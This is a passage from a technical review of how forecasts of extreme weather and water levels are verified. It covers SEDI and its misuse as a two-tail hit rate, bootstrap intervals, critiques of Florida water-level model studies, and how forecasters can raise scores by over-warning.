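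m / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent events. With ten-day floods and a correlation of 0.5, 200 flood days are worth about 36 events, and the standard error is 0.085.

Extreme events also cluster in space. Magnusson and colleagues pooled wind data from about 1,600 European stations. In a three-month season, a threshold at the 98th percentile gives nearly 2,900 events across all the stations, but one storm can account for many of these on a single day. Pooling adds information when distant stations have different weather, but much less than 2,900 independent events would. A global model with a quarter-degree grid has about a million points, and neighbouring points usually share the same storm or heatwave.

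### Resampling in blocks

Researchers can allow for these runs with a block bootstrap. They cut the test period into blocks of consecutive days, then draw blocks at random, with replacement, until they have a new record of the original length. Most floods stay intact because the days within each block are kept together. Researchers then calculate SEDI for the new record and repeat the process, typically at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

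For forecasts on a map, resampling must keep each day's map whole, or it will treat neighbouring points as independent. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) avoids this by averaging its scores over the map before resampling them in time. *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (2026) resamples entire atmospheric river events, in which long, narrow bands of moist air bring rain. It scores rainfall in overlapping 24-hour windows, so successive scores share some of the same rain. Its intervals remain narrow because it has many separate events.

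The blocks should be longer than the time over which the weather stays correlated. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) uses five-day blocks, about the time a weather system takes to pass, and reaches the same conclusions with one-day and ten-day blocks. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026) uses 30-day blocks and also checks 10 and 60 days. Droughts need even longer blocks. Liu and colleagues warn that their own 15-day blocks may not capture the uncertainty in the SPI, since consecutive three-month totals share two months of rain. But a short record contains few long blocks, and 211 days contain only seven full blocks of 30 days.

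If a record has two isolated event days and researchers resample single days, about 13% of the new records will contain neither, and SEDI will be undefined for them. Leaving those records out would make the result look more certain than it is. Researchers who take the event threshold or the recalibration from the test data should also recalculate it for each new record. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* keeps its model and calibration data fixed, and acknowledges that its intervals therefore understate the total uncertainty.

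Allowing for runs can change the conclusion. It roughly doubled the width of the intervals in one economic example in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* by Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026). They also point out that researchers often make many comparisons at once, across variables, places and forecast ranges. With 20 independent comparisons and 95% intervals, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is 64%. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to use 99.75% intervals for each comparison, which are about 50% wider. They developed their method for average scores, and SEDI is not an average over days, but anyone who reports SEDI for many variables and thresholds faces the same problem.

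### Borrowing from less extreme events

Resampling cannot add floods that are missing from the record. Katz (2006), in *Forecast verification of extremes*, argued that contingency tables are of limited use for extremes because so few cases fall in the relevant cells, and suggested extreme-value theory as an alternative. Ferro developed such a method from the rule that, for rare events and recalibrated forecasts, the share of cases that are hits is κp^(1/η), where p is the base rate. The method estimates κ and η from moderately rare events, then uses the rule to calculate scores for rarer ones.

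Suppose that in 1,000 days there are 100 events above the 90th percentile and the forecaster catches 55. On Ferro's −ln scale, the top 10% of values starts at 2.3, so all 55 hits have both numbers above 2.3. Take the smaller number for each hit and subtract 2.3. Under the rule, the average of these excesses is an estimate of η. If it is 0.8, the hit rate at a rarer base rate p is

H = 0.55 × (p / 0.1)^(1/0.8 − 1)

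For events that occur on one day in 100, this gives a hit rate of 0.31 and a SEDI of 0.64. For events that occur on one day in 1,000, the hit rate is 0.17. A direct count would include only one such event, so its hit rate could only be 0 or 1.

The model improves precision more for rarer events. By a rough calculation that treats the days as independent, the standard error of the hit rate for one-in-100 events is 0.12 with the model and 0.15 with a direct count. For one-in-1,000 events, it is 0.14 with the model and 0.38 with a direct count.

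Ferro tested the method on 22 months of daily rainfall in mid-Wales, using forecasts from two weather models. The direct scores became degenerate for the rarest events, while the modelled scores changed smoothly and were more precise, even for return periods approaching the length of the record. The journal version, *A Probability Model for Verifying Deterministic Forecasts of Extreme Events*, also gives confidence regions for the two parameters.

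The weak point is the assumption that the same rule holds at higher thresholds. Once a river spills onto its flood plain, for example, its level may respond differently to rain. If the record contains hardly any such floods, the estimates for large floods will come from smaller ones, and the calculated interval will not account for the difference in behaviour.

### Rarity against certainty

The earlier example in which the share of hits is p^1.2 shows the trade-off. With ten years of daily data and independent events, the results would be:

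| Base rate | Event days | SEDI | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 365 | 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.83 |
| 1% | 37 | 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.85 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 0.69 | 0.32 to 1.06 |

The last interval extends above 1, the maximum for SEDI, so the approximation is not valid there. Runs of flood days would widen all three intervals.

No row is best for every purpose. With the threshold in the first row, skill can be measured precisely, but most of the days counted are not floods. The last row covers the days that matter most to a town by the river, but the data cannot distinguish a mediocre forecast from an excellent one. Magnusson and colleagues chose the 98th percentile as a compromise, though they acknowledged that weather at this level is not severe in many places.

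Reporting several thresholds, as *FuXi-Extreme* does with the 90th, 95th, 98th and 99.5th percentiles, shows whether one model's advantage grows or shrinks as events become rarer. Each score also needs an uncertainty interval and a count of separate floods or storms. Without them, a reader could see the score drop from 0.79 to 0.69 in the table and conclude that the forecasts get worse for the biggest floods, even though the 0.69 is based on four days that may all belong to the same flood.

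## Why do some water-level studies report a different score under the same name?

Several recent studies of water levels in Florida report a forecast score under the name Symmetric Extremal Dependence Index (SEDI), but their formula differs from the one Ferro and Stephenson published in 2011. It gives the share of observed extremes, high and low combined, for which the forecast was also beyond the same threshold. "Two-tail hit rate" is a clearer name for this score.

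The two-tail hit rate does not penalize false alarms, so it can rank two forecasts in the opposite order from the 2011 formula. It also gives different values for the same forecasts. The forecaster in Ferro and Stephenson's example catches 55% of events and has a SEDI of 0.71, while a two-tail hit rate of 0.71 means a forecaster caught 71% of the extremes.

### Counting highs and lows together

Suppose a hydrologist sets a low threshold and a high threshold for a gauge. Each observed level is then low, normal or high, and so is each forecast. Rangaraj and colleagues, who compared water-level forecasts in the Florida Everglades, use this formula:

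two-tail hit rate = (lows forecast as low + highs forecast as high) / (observed lows + observed highs)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is an average of the hit rates for lows and highs, weighted by how many of each occurred. In a wet year with 60 highs and 5 lows, the hit rate for highs gets about 92% of the weight.

Forecasts on normal days don't enter the formula at all. A model could place every normal day above the flood threshold without losing anything.

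Random forecasts score above zero. If the thresholds mark the lowest and highest tenths of days, a forecaster who labels a random tenth of days "low" and another random tenth "high" will correctly label about a tenth of each extreme and score 0.10. Labelling more days as extreme raises the score. When lows and highs are equally common, the score for random labels is half the share of days labelled extreme.

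Suppose two forecasts, a cautious one (A) and a less cautious one (B), cover the same 1,000 days, with 100 highs and 100 lows. Each forecast does as well on the highs as on the lows, so the counts below apply to either.

| In each tail | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 50 | 80 |
| Misses | 50 | 20 |
| False alarms | 10 | 300 |
| Correct negatives | 890 | 600 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.01 | 0.33 |
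| Two-tail hit rate | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| SEDI (2011 formula) | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Forecast B has the higher two-tail hit rate, but forecast A has the higher SEDI. B labels 760 of the 1,000 days as extreme, and assigning that many extreme labels at random would give a hit rate of 0.38. A labels 120 days as extreme, for which the random hit rate would be 0.06.

Some users might still choose B. Over the two tails, it catches 60 more extremes than A but raises 580 more false alarms, or about ten for each extra catch. B is the better choice if missing a flood harms a town more than ten false alarms do. But the two-tail hit rate would favour B even if the extra false alarms did far more harm than the missed floods.

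Adding the tails together is also a problem for anyone interested mainly in floods. With equal numbers of highs and lows, a model that catches 90% of the lows and 36% of the highs scores 0.63, the same as a model that catches 63% of each, even though the first would be a poor choice for flood warnings and a good one for drought.

Like other hit rates, the two-tail hit rate tends to fall as the thresholds become more extreme, which makes it less useful than SEDI for rare events.

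### How the name came to cover another formula

In 2023 *FuXi-Extreme* still gave the 2011 formula, which ranges from −1 to 1. The following year, Xu and colleagues described SEDI differently in *ExtremeCast*, which proposes a training loss for extreme weather. They cite Ferro and Stephenson, and cite *FuXi-Extreme* for the choice of thresholds, but describe SEDI as the "hit rate" when each pixel is classified as extreme or normal weather. This description doesn't show which formula they used, but it omits the false-alarm rate, so a reader relying on it alone could easily calculate the two-tail hit rate instead.

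The next link is *WEATHER-5K* (2024), which introduces a dataset for testing forecasts at individual weather stations. It contains ten years of hourly temperature, dew point, wind speed, wind direction and air pressure from 5,672 stations. Three of its authors, Wanghan Xu, Tao Han and Lei Bai, also worked on *ExtremeCast*. Four later papers use the two-tail formula and cite *WEATHER-5K* in connection with that formula. Three of them are about water levels in Florida, and none of those three cites Ferro and Stephenson.

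The dataset paper has appeared under several titles, which makes the definition of SEDI hard to trace. *Uncovering Insights of Compound Flooding with Data-Driven AI*, one of the water papers, cites it as *How far are today's time-series models from real-world weather forecasting applications?*. The machine-learning conference ICML lists a version called *Benchmarking Physics-Informed Time-Series Models for Operational Global Station Weather Forecasting*, which adds a new forecasting model. A reader could mistake these versions for independent sources with the same definition of SEDI.

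Researchers who forecast weather with the same dataset have also adopted the score. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *WSSM*, compared their model with five others on 100 of the stations. They report SEDI as a percentage and describe it as a measure of "precision on abrupt change", but give no formula. In machine learning, precision means the share of forecast events that happened, which the two-tail hit rate does not measure.

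The values in *WSSM* look like hit rates. One simple model, DLinear, scores 5.2% for the most extreme temperatures two days ahead. Under the 2011 formula, that would be barely better than chance, which is hard to believe because the model's input includes the previous 48 hours of temperatures, enough to show whether a heatwave is under way. The score is more plausible as a hit rate, since if the thresholds cut off 0.5% of values in each tail, 5.2% is about ten times the hit rate of random forecasts that predict extremes with the right frequency.

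Yang and colleagues highlight an improvement from 0.21 to 2.81 for the most extreme wind directions five days ahead. If these are hit rates in percent, the better model still misses 97% of the extremes. Extreme wind direction is also a questionable event to score, because direction runs from 0 to 360 degrees and the lowest and highest values both mean wind from roughly the north. A forecast of 359 degrees when the wind blows from 1 degree is almost perfect, but the formula counts it as the wrong extreme.

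*TSSM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same researchers, reports average gains of 61% for extreme events and 10% for overall accuracy. Large relative gains are easier to achieve when the starting values are low. For example, raising a hit rate from 2% to 3.2% is a gain of 60%.

In September 2026 the group addressed the missing false alarms. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGIO*, observe that earlier work used SEDI as the recall of extreme events, meaning their hit rate, and that many false alarms would be unacceptable in practice. They combine the two-tail hit rate with precision to make a score they call F1-SEDI:

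F1-SEDI = 2 × hit rate × precision / (hit rate + precision)

This reverses the ranking of the two example forecasts. Forecast A has a precision of 100/120, or 0.83, and an F1-SEDI of 0.63. Forecast B has a precision of 160/760, or 0.21, and an F1-SEDI of 0.33. Yang and colleagues also stopped scoring extremes of wind direction, because direction is circular.

F1-SEDI also differs from the 2011 index. It equals 2 × CSI / (1 + CSI), where CSI is the critical success index calculated from the hits, misses and false alarms in both tails. It therefore ranks forecasts exactly as CSI does and, like CSI, usually falls towards zero as events become rarer. Random forecasts with the right frequencies still score 0.10 at thresholds of 10% and 90%. *UniGIO* corrects the most obvious fault of the two-tail hit rate, but forecasters still have the same problem comparing moderate extremes with severe ones.

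### Seventeen models in the Everglades

The Everglades are a wetland in southern Florida where managers use gates and pumps to control water flow. Rangaraj and colleagues tested 17 models at five gauging stations there. They trained 12 of the models on local data from October 2020 to July 2023. The other five were foundation models, which had already been trained on large collections of time series and were not trained further on the Everglades data.

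Each model saw the previous 100 days of water levels, flows, rainfall and evaporation, and forecast the water level 7, 14, 21 and 28 days ahead. The test covered 211 days from late January to late August 2024. Rangaraj and colleagues scored the 28-day forecasts for extremes, with thresholds at 10% and 90%. The results for seven of the models, with errors in feet, were:

| Model | MAE | Rank on MAE | Two-tail hit rate | Rank on hit rate |
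|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | 0.088 | 1 | 0.710 | 1 |
| NBEATS | 0.176 | 2 | 0.310 | 5 |
| PatchTST | 0.193 | 6 | 0.174 | 10 |
| TSMixerx | 0.358 | 13 | 0.659 | 2 |
| Timer | 0.385 | 15 | 0.000 | 17 |
| DLinear | 0.392 | 16 | 0.430 | 4 |
| Informer | 0.478 | 17 | 0.498 | 3 |

Chronos, one of the foundation models, comes first on both measures. Its typical error is about 3 cm, which makes wild false alarms unlikely, so its lead is convincing despite the formula. Rangaraj and colleagues suggest that it did well because its training data included daily rain, snow and temperature records from 48 US states. The other foundation models were not trained on those records or similar ones. That would explain why a model with no local training beat 12 locally trained models, though the study doesn't test this.

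Below first place, the models' ranking by average error has almost no relationship to their ranking for extremes. The rank correlation across all 17 models is 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. Informer and DLinear have the largest average errors but rank third and fourth for extremes.

A forecast stuck above the high threshold every day would score about 0.5, because it would catch all of the highs and none of the lows. One stuck below the low threshold would get about the same score. Informer's scores at the five stations are 0.500, 0.488, 0.487, 0.512 and 0.500. A stuck forecast is a simpler explanation for these scores than average errors hiding skill at the extremes, and it fits the numbers better.

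The scores in the study are nearly all multiples of 1/41 or 1/42, which implies about 21 highs and 21 lows at each station. A stuck forecast would catch 20 or 21 of 41 extremes, or 21 of 42, and score 0.488, 0.512 or 0.500. Informer's scores match these values, apart from a rounding difference in one. Its errors at stations P33 and G620 also suggest a constant offset, because RMSE equals MAE when every error is the same size, and Informer's RMSE there is only about 11% higher than its MAE. The third-best score in the comparison may well belong to a model whose forecasts did not distinguish high days from low ones, which a plot of the forecasts would confirm or rule out.

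The near-constant number of extremes also suggests that Rangaraj and colleagues took the thresholds from the test period. If so, a "high" is a level that was high for those seven months, and it may not be a flood.

TSMixerx is a harder case because a stuck forecast can't score 0.659. At P33 it catches 83% of the extremes against 66% for Chronos, and it also beats Chronos at G620 and NESRS1. But its MAE is more than three times that of Chronos at all three stations. Rangaraj and colleagues plotted its forecasts and found that they followed the general trend but missed abrupt changes. They acknowledge several false alarms between days 140 and 170, but emphasise that the model predicted most of the extremes.

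A model can catch extremes just by exaggerating the swings in water level. Suppose a model gets the timing of every rise and fall right but doubles every departure from the average. If the levels follow a normal distribution, it catches every extreme and scores 1, but it puts 52% of days beyond the thresholds instead of 20%. Its MAE is the same as if it had predicted the average every day, which would score 0.

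In that case the exaggerated forecasts contain excellent information that recalibration would recover. TSMixerx may likewise be exaggerating a useful signal, or its forecasts may swing too widely with little skill in timing. The two-tail hit rate can't distinguish between these explanations. Counting false alarms over the whole test would help, and computing SEDI after recalibration would help more.

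Low scores also need careful interpretation. Timer misses every extreme at every station, and TSMixer, a close relative of TSMixerx, scores only 0.131 despite having the fourth-lowest MAE. Models that rarely forecast an extreme cannot score well, even if their highest forecasts fall on the right days. Recalibration would show whether the only problem with these forecasts was that their peaks were too low.

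### Adding similar episodes from the past

Chronos uses only the previous 100 days of data, which may contain nothing like the coming flood or dry spell. Rangaraj, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Foundation Models for Water Level Prediction in the Everglades*, tried to improve its forecasts by supplying earlier episodes from the same wetland. Their system searches the record for periods that resemble the present one. It places each of these episodes, including what happened next, before the current data, runs Chronos on each combined series, and averages the forecasts.

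The study compares two ways of choosing the episodes. Sim-RAF converts each 100-day window into a list of 512 numbers and picks the windows whose lists are closest. MI-RAF picks windows with high mutual information, a measure of how much one series reveals about another. For 28-day forecasts from May to December 2024, the results were:

| Method | MAE (feet) | RMSE (feet) | Two-tail hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
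| Chronos alone | 0.200 | 0.311 | 0.488 |
| Chronos with Sim-RAF | 0.186 | 0.293 | 0.557 |
| Chronos with MI-RAF | 0.173 | 0.288 | 0.529 |

Both methods improve on Chronos by every measure. Since the average errors fell as the hit rate rose, the gain probably did not come only from forecasting extremes more often. It is less clear which of the two methods is better, because MI-RAF has smaller errors but Sim-RAF catches more extremes. Without false-alarm counts, we can't tell whether Sim-RAF is better at recognising extremes or simply predicts them more often.

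Sim-RAF's advantage on extremes also comes from only a few days. The published scores are consistent with about 40 extreme days at each station. If so, Sim-RAF detects 14 more extreme days than Chronos across all five stations. Ten of those are at G620, where the score rises from 0.525 for Chronos to 0.775 for Sim-RAF, and all ten could belong to one or two episodes. At P33 and NESRS1, the two models detect the same number of extreme days.

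Chronos scored 0.710 in the first study and 0.488 in the second, at the same stations and with the same threshold percentages. The test periods overlap by only about three and a half months, so the scores should not be compared across studies. Yet the second study's errors for two competing models, KAN and iTransformer, match the first study's to three decimal places at every station and forecast range, as do TimeMixer's 28-day scores for extremes. Rangaraj and colleagues probably carried these figures over from the earlier test period. If so, the figures are not a fair comparison for the new methods. The comparison with Chronos is unaffected because its figures are new.

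### Compound flooding in South Florida

A compound flood has several causes at once, such as heavy rain on ground that is already full of water while a high tide blocks the drains. *Uncovering Insights of Compound Flooding with Data-Driven AI* examines such floods with hourly records from 2,452 monitoring stations in South Florida between 1985 and 2024. Its main comparison covers 16 models in the areas around Orlando, Fort Myers and Miami. The study divides the records into eight periods and tests the models on the last year of each. The models use two days of data to forecast one, three, five and seven days ahead.

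The study uses the two-tail formula but labels its thresholds differently from the Everglades papers. Its "10%" means the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of values, so random forecasts with the right frequencies would score 0.05 instead of 0.10. The errors have no units because the researchers rescaled each series to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Averaged over the four forecast ranges, the results include:

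| Model | MAE | MSE | Hit rate at 10% | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.629 | 0.508 | 0.271 |
| ModernTCN | 0.159 | 0.216 | 0.628 | 0.513 | 0.283 |
| PatchTST | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.625 | 0.504 | 0.271 |
| GPT4TS | 0.173 | 0.162 | 0.616 | 0.492 | 0.257 |
| MLP | 0.149 | 0.117 | 0.530 | 0.395 | 0.172 |
| Random, right frequencies | – | – | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.005 |

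MSE is the mean squared error, or RMSE squared. MLP, a plain neural network, has the lowest MSE but detects far fewer extremes than ModernTCN, whose MSE is almost twice as large. ModernTCN scores best at 5% and 1%, while iTransformer scores slightly better at 10%.

Every model's hit rate falls as the thresholds tighten, as expected. ModernTCN catches 63% of the extremes at the 10% setting and 28% at 1%. But its advantage over random forecasts with the right frequencies grows from about 13 times to 57 times.

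The researchers conclude that average errors can hide how models behave in floods. Their example is ModernTCN, which scores well on extremes despite weaker average accuracy. The MLP's results partly support this conclusion, since squared error favours cautious forecasts and the MLP has the lowest MSE but only a modest hit rate.

However, the table as a whole shows more agreement than the researchers' term "decoupling" suggests. The rank correlation between MAE and the 10% hit rate is 0.75 across the 16 models, compared with 0.06 in the Everglades. PatchTST and iTransformer have the two lowest MAEs and are also in the top three for extremes. Choosing a model by MAE alone would have given almost as good a 10% hit rate as choosing by the hit rate itself.

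ModernTCN's small lead is also hard to judge without knowing its false alarms. The researchers explain that a small MAE with a large MSE suggests forecasts that are usually accurate but occasionally far off. If some of those large errors came from forecasting extremes that never happened, they would raise the MSE without changing the hit rate. The published scores are consistent with two explanations: ModernTCN could have gained its lead by forecasting extremes more often, or by correctly predicting extremes that other models smoothed away.

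A case study of Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in September 2022, gives some reason for doubt. The researchers plotted 24-hour forecasts at three stations on the Kissimmee River. Most models captured the rise in water level, but ModernTCN responded late and forecast peaks that were too low. Transformer models responded faster, although one of them, iTransformer, overshot at some stations. This is only one storm, but a flood forecaster would want to use the model with the best score for extremes in this kind of event. One possible explanation is that part of ModernTCN's score came from forecasting low water levels well, since the two-tail hit rate does not report highs separately.

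*Uncovering Insights of Compound Flooding with Data-Driven AI* also identifies groundwater as a dominant predictor of flood severity. The researchers base this on how much MAE and MSE change when they remove groundwater, rainfall, or gate and pump records from the models' inputs. They report no score for extremes in this test, although they had argued that such average errors can hide what happens in floods.

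The changes are also small or inconsistent. Removing groundwater data raises PatchTST's MAE from 0.1376 to 0.1391, or about 1%, and iTransformer's by even less. TSMixer and TimesNet become more accurate without it. Groundwater may well matter a lot in floods, since saturated ground can't absorb more rain, but this test mostly measures its value on ordinary days. Repeating the test with hits and false alarms for high water levels would measure its value in floods more directly.

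### Recognising which formula a paper used

The formula is the surest sign of which score a study used. The 2011 index contains logarithms of the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, and one minus each rate. The two-tail hit rate has no logarithms and uses only counts of days beyond a low and a high threshold. *Synergistic Neural Forecasting of Air Pollution with Stochastic Sampling* (2025) prints the 2011 formula and defines both rates from the four counts of the contingency table. *PARDIG* and *FuXi-Extreme* also give the 2011 version.

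Logarithms alone are not enough, however. Under the name SEDI, *YingLong-weather* prints the formula for the extremal dependence index (EDI), which lacks the terms in one minus each rate. Confusing these two does less harm because both count false alarms, but their values differ. Applied to forecasts A and B from the earlier example, the formulas give:

| Formula | Range | Random forecasts, right frequencies | Forecast A | Forecast B |
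|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDI (2011) | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| EDI | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Two-tail hit rate | 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| F1-SEDI | 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

If a paper prints no formula, readers can check the stated range next. A range of 0 to 1 suggests that the score is the two-tail hit rate, and any negative value rules that out. Words such as "recall" or "hit rate" in the description also suggest the two-tail hit rate, as does a single score covering both highs and lows, because the 2011 index scores one kind of event at a time. A citation of Ferro and Stephenson is weaker evidence that a paper used the 2011 index, because Xu and colleagues cite them but describe the score as a hit rate.

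The reported values can also help identify which score a study used. If a test has 41 extreme days and every score is a multiple of 1/41, the scores are almost certainly hit rates. A score close to 0.5 for a model with very poor average accuracy is also suspicious. An exact zero is less informative, because Najafi and colleagues, who use the 2011 index, also enter zero for some models with no hits.

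Converting a two-tail hit rate into SEDI requires the number of false alarms. If Chronos had forecast highs and lows exactly as often as they occurred, and had caught 71% of each, its SEDI would have been 0.85 in both tails. With the same hit rate but more false alarms, it would have been lower. The data and code for both the South Florida study and the retrieval study are public, so others could rerun the models, count the false alarms and calculate SEDI separately for high and low water.

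## Can a forecaster raise the score without forecasting better?

A forecaster can often raise SEDI just by issuing more warnings, unless the evaluator recalibrates the forecasts first. Recalibration removes that incentive, but it also hides a bias that matters to the people who receive the warnings. If researchers score only the days on which a flood occurred, exaggerated forecasts can also outscore honest ones, even under a score that rewards honesty over the full record.

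### What counts as hedging

Hedging usually means changing a forecast to get a better score, but meteorologists have not settled on an exact definition, and Ferro and Stephenson distinguish several.

Hedging, in the broadest definition, means issuing a forecast that differs from one's real judgement. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of a flood can't express that with a yes or a no. Every yes/no forecast is therefore a hedge unless the forecaster is certain, and SEDI is no better or worse in this respect than any other yes/no score.

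Another definition is based on the instruction forecasters are given, such as "warn whenever the chance of a flood is above 30%". A score is consistent with an instruction if forecasters get their best expected score by following it. If a different rule would give a better expected score, they have a reason to ignore their employer's instruction.

A forecaster can also change forecasts without using any information about the weather. In Ferro and Stephenson's invented table, the forecaster has 55 hits and 45 false alarms, and SEDI is 0.71. If she cancels a fifth of her warnings at random, she loses 11 hits and 9 false alarms, and SEDI falls to 0.63. If she instead adds warnings on a random fifth of the days without one, she gains 9 hits and 171 false alarms, and SEDI falls to 0.55.

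Ferro and Stephenson proved a result of this kind for the extremal dependence index (EDI). Cancelling a share α of the warnings at random multiplies both the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F by 1 − α, so the score becomes

EDI = (ln F − ln H) / [ln F + ln H + 2 ln(1 − α)]

The top of the fraction stays the same while the bottom grows in size, which moves the score towards zero. Random cancellation therefore helps only forecasters who were already worse than chance. For SEDI, numerical experiments suggested the same, but Ferro and Stephenson had no proof. One can easily prove that SEDI rises with H and falls with F, but this property is necessary, not sufficient, for a score to resist random switching.

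### The probability at which to warn

Every yes/no score implies a probability above which a forecaster should predict the event. Suppose she already has a long record and is deciding whether to issue one more warning. If the event happens, the warning raises her hit rate, and if not, it raises her false-alarm rate. For a score that depends only on H and F, the warning is worthwhile when

q / (1 − q) > s × p / (1 − p)

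Here q is her probability for the event, p is the base rate, and s is how much H must rise to offset each unit increase in F. For the Peirce score, s is always 1, so the threshold is the base rate. For SEDI, s depends on H and F.

In the table with 55 hits, s is about 2 and the base rate is 10%, so the forecaster maximises SEDI by warning when the chance exceeds about 18%. In Ferro and Stephenson's wetter period, H and F are the same but the base rate is 30%, which raises the threshold to 47%. The best threshold therefore depends on the base rate, even though SEDI itself does not. Since she can't know the final table in advance, no fixed instruction such as "warn above 30%" is consistent with SEDI.

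Different scores can imply very different thresholds for the same forecaster. If Finley had been able to put a probability on each tornado, his 1884 results imply these thresholds for his next forecast:

| Score to improve | Forecast a tornado if its chance exceeds |
|---|---|
| Fraction correct | 50% |
| Critical success index (CSI) | 19% |
| SEDI | 5% |
| Peirce score | 1.8% |
| Hit rate or extreme dependency score | 0% |

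The CSI threshold is a/(2a + b + c), so it is lower for less skilful forecasters. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, point out that this can work against a public warning service. The service may want more confidence before it warns several days ahead, but forecasts at that range are less skilful, so a forecaster who maximises CSI will warn on weaker evidence. They also object to the Peirce score because its threshold changes with the number of events so far, so a forecaster might warn at a risk of 5% at first and at 2% later. They do not discuss SEDI, but its threshold changes too.

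Avalanche forecasters have to choose a threshold, k, when they set up a method that looks for past days similar to today. The method predicts an avalanche if at least k of those days had one. Ebert and Milne discuss a 2004 study by Heierli and colleagues, in which the Peirce score was highest at k = 2 in Switzerland and k = 3 in Scotland. The Heidke score was highest at k = 3 in Switzerland and k = 5 in Scotland, which would mean fewer warnings. Ebert and Milne prefer the Peirce score because, for rare events, it penalises a miss more than a false alarm, though they accept that this encourages more false alarms. In the Swiss data, at least 70% of avalanche predictions were wrong at every value of k.

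### Raising SEDI by warning more often

Suppose a hydrologist rates the risk of flooding each day. Her ratings follow a bell curve on ordinary days and the same curve, shifted up by two standard deviations, on flood days. She also knows what probability of flooding each rating implies. Over 10,000 days with 100 floods, her expected results depend on how readily she warns:

| Warn if the chance of a flood exceeds | Hits | False alarms | Warnings per flood | SEDI |
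|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 16% | 32 | 68 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 7% | 50 | 225 | 2.8 | 0.72 |
| 1% | 84 | 1,571 | 17 | 0.83 |
| 0.14% | 98 | 4,950 | 50 | 0.72 |

Lowering the forecaster's warning threshold from 16% to 1% raises SEDI from 0.65 to 0.83, although she knows no more about the river than before. She gains 52 hits but adds about 1,500 false alarms. If she warned even more readily, SEDI would fall again while the extreme dependency score kept rising, so Ferro and Stephenson are right that SEDI is harder to hedge. But in this example SEDI peaks when the share of floods she misses equals the share of ordinary days on which she raises a false alarm. When floods are rare, she has to issue a very large number of warnings to reach that peak.

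Najafi and colleagues scored the high rainfall estimate without recalibrating it. This effect may have raised its score, since the estimate forecast extreme rain far more often than extreme rain occurred.

Taggart and colleagues provide an example from real warnings. They compared two sets of next-day rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales over two years. One was automated, and meteorologists edited the other, which was the official forecast. Under both, the rule was to warn of more than 50 mm in a day if the forecast probability exceeded 25%. Combining their two categories of heavy rain gives these results:

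| Forecast | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Frequency bias | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 228 | 205 | 296 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Official | 346 | 531 | 178 | 1.67 | 0.87 |

The official forecast scores clearly higher on SEDI than the automated one. But the two are almost equal for someone who considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, which is the weighting that makes it sensible to warn at a 25% chance. If each miss counts as three false alarms, the automated forecast totals 1,093 and the official one 1,065. Some of the SEDI gap may still reflect better information, since Taggart and colleagues found that the official forecast would have been marginally better after correcting both for bias.

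If the hydrologist recalibrated her forecasts to give as many warnings as there are floods, SEDI would be 0.65 in every row of her table. She could then raise her score only by ranking the days better, which is the main argument for using SEDI to measure a system's potential.

### What recalibration hides

The hydrologist's recalibrated SEDI is 0.65 whether she warns at 50% or at 1%, but a town by the river receives her actual warnings, not the recalibrated ones. If she warns at 50%, 90 of the 100 floods arrive without warning. If she warns at 1%, the town gets 17 warnings for every flood and may stop listening.

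Ferro and Stephenson address this by reporting the frequency bias of the raw forecasts separately. In *PARDIG*, for example, the frequency bias shows that the two weather-model products predict rain above 0.2 mm an hour too often but predict hardly any of the heaviest rain. SEDI alone would not show this.

Bias can account for a large part of the difference between two models. Munim, Saiem and colleagues (2026), in *A Free Knob*, tested this on short-range forecasts of storms seen by radar. For the most intense storms, one version of a neural network had a CSI 29.5% lower than a separately trained version of the same network. They then adjusted each model's intensities to match the range of values observed in a separate set of storms. The adjustment could not change which points on a map had the highest forecast values, so it could not improve where a model placed a storm. Afterwards, the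 model that had scored lower was 5.3% ahead. The adjustment reversed 64 of 450 comparisons among six sets of forecasts.

The original ranking is right for someone who will use the forecasts as they are, while the adjusted ranking is more relevant to someone who can correct them first. Munim and colleagues worked out the adjustment using storms outside the test, so a forecaster could have made the same correction in practice. Like Ferro and Stephenson, they recommend reporting frequency bias beside the score.

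A frequency bias far from 1 does not always mean that something is wrong. Taggart and colleagues show that a forecaster whose probabilities are perfectly calibrated can issue fewer warnings than there are events if she warns at 50%. The hydrologist's probabilities are calibrated this way, and at 50% she issues only 15 warnings for 100 floods. Recalibration would assess her at 16%, which suits a town for which a missed flood is about five times as bad as a false alarm. A town that weighs these errors differently might need a different level, and the system with the best recalibrated SEDI may not be the best one there.

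Taggart and colleagues therefore recommend that a warning service first choose the probability based on those costs, then use a score consistent with it. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) extends their approach to warnings that combine how severe a hazard could be with how likely it is.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People often evaluate forecasts only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use the case to illustrate that if people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

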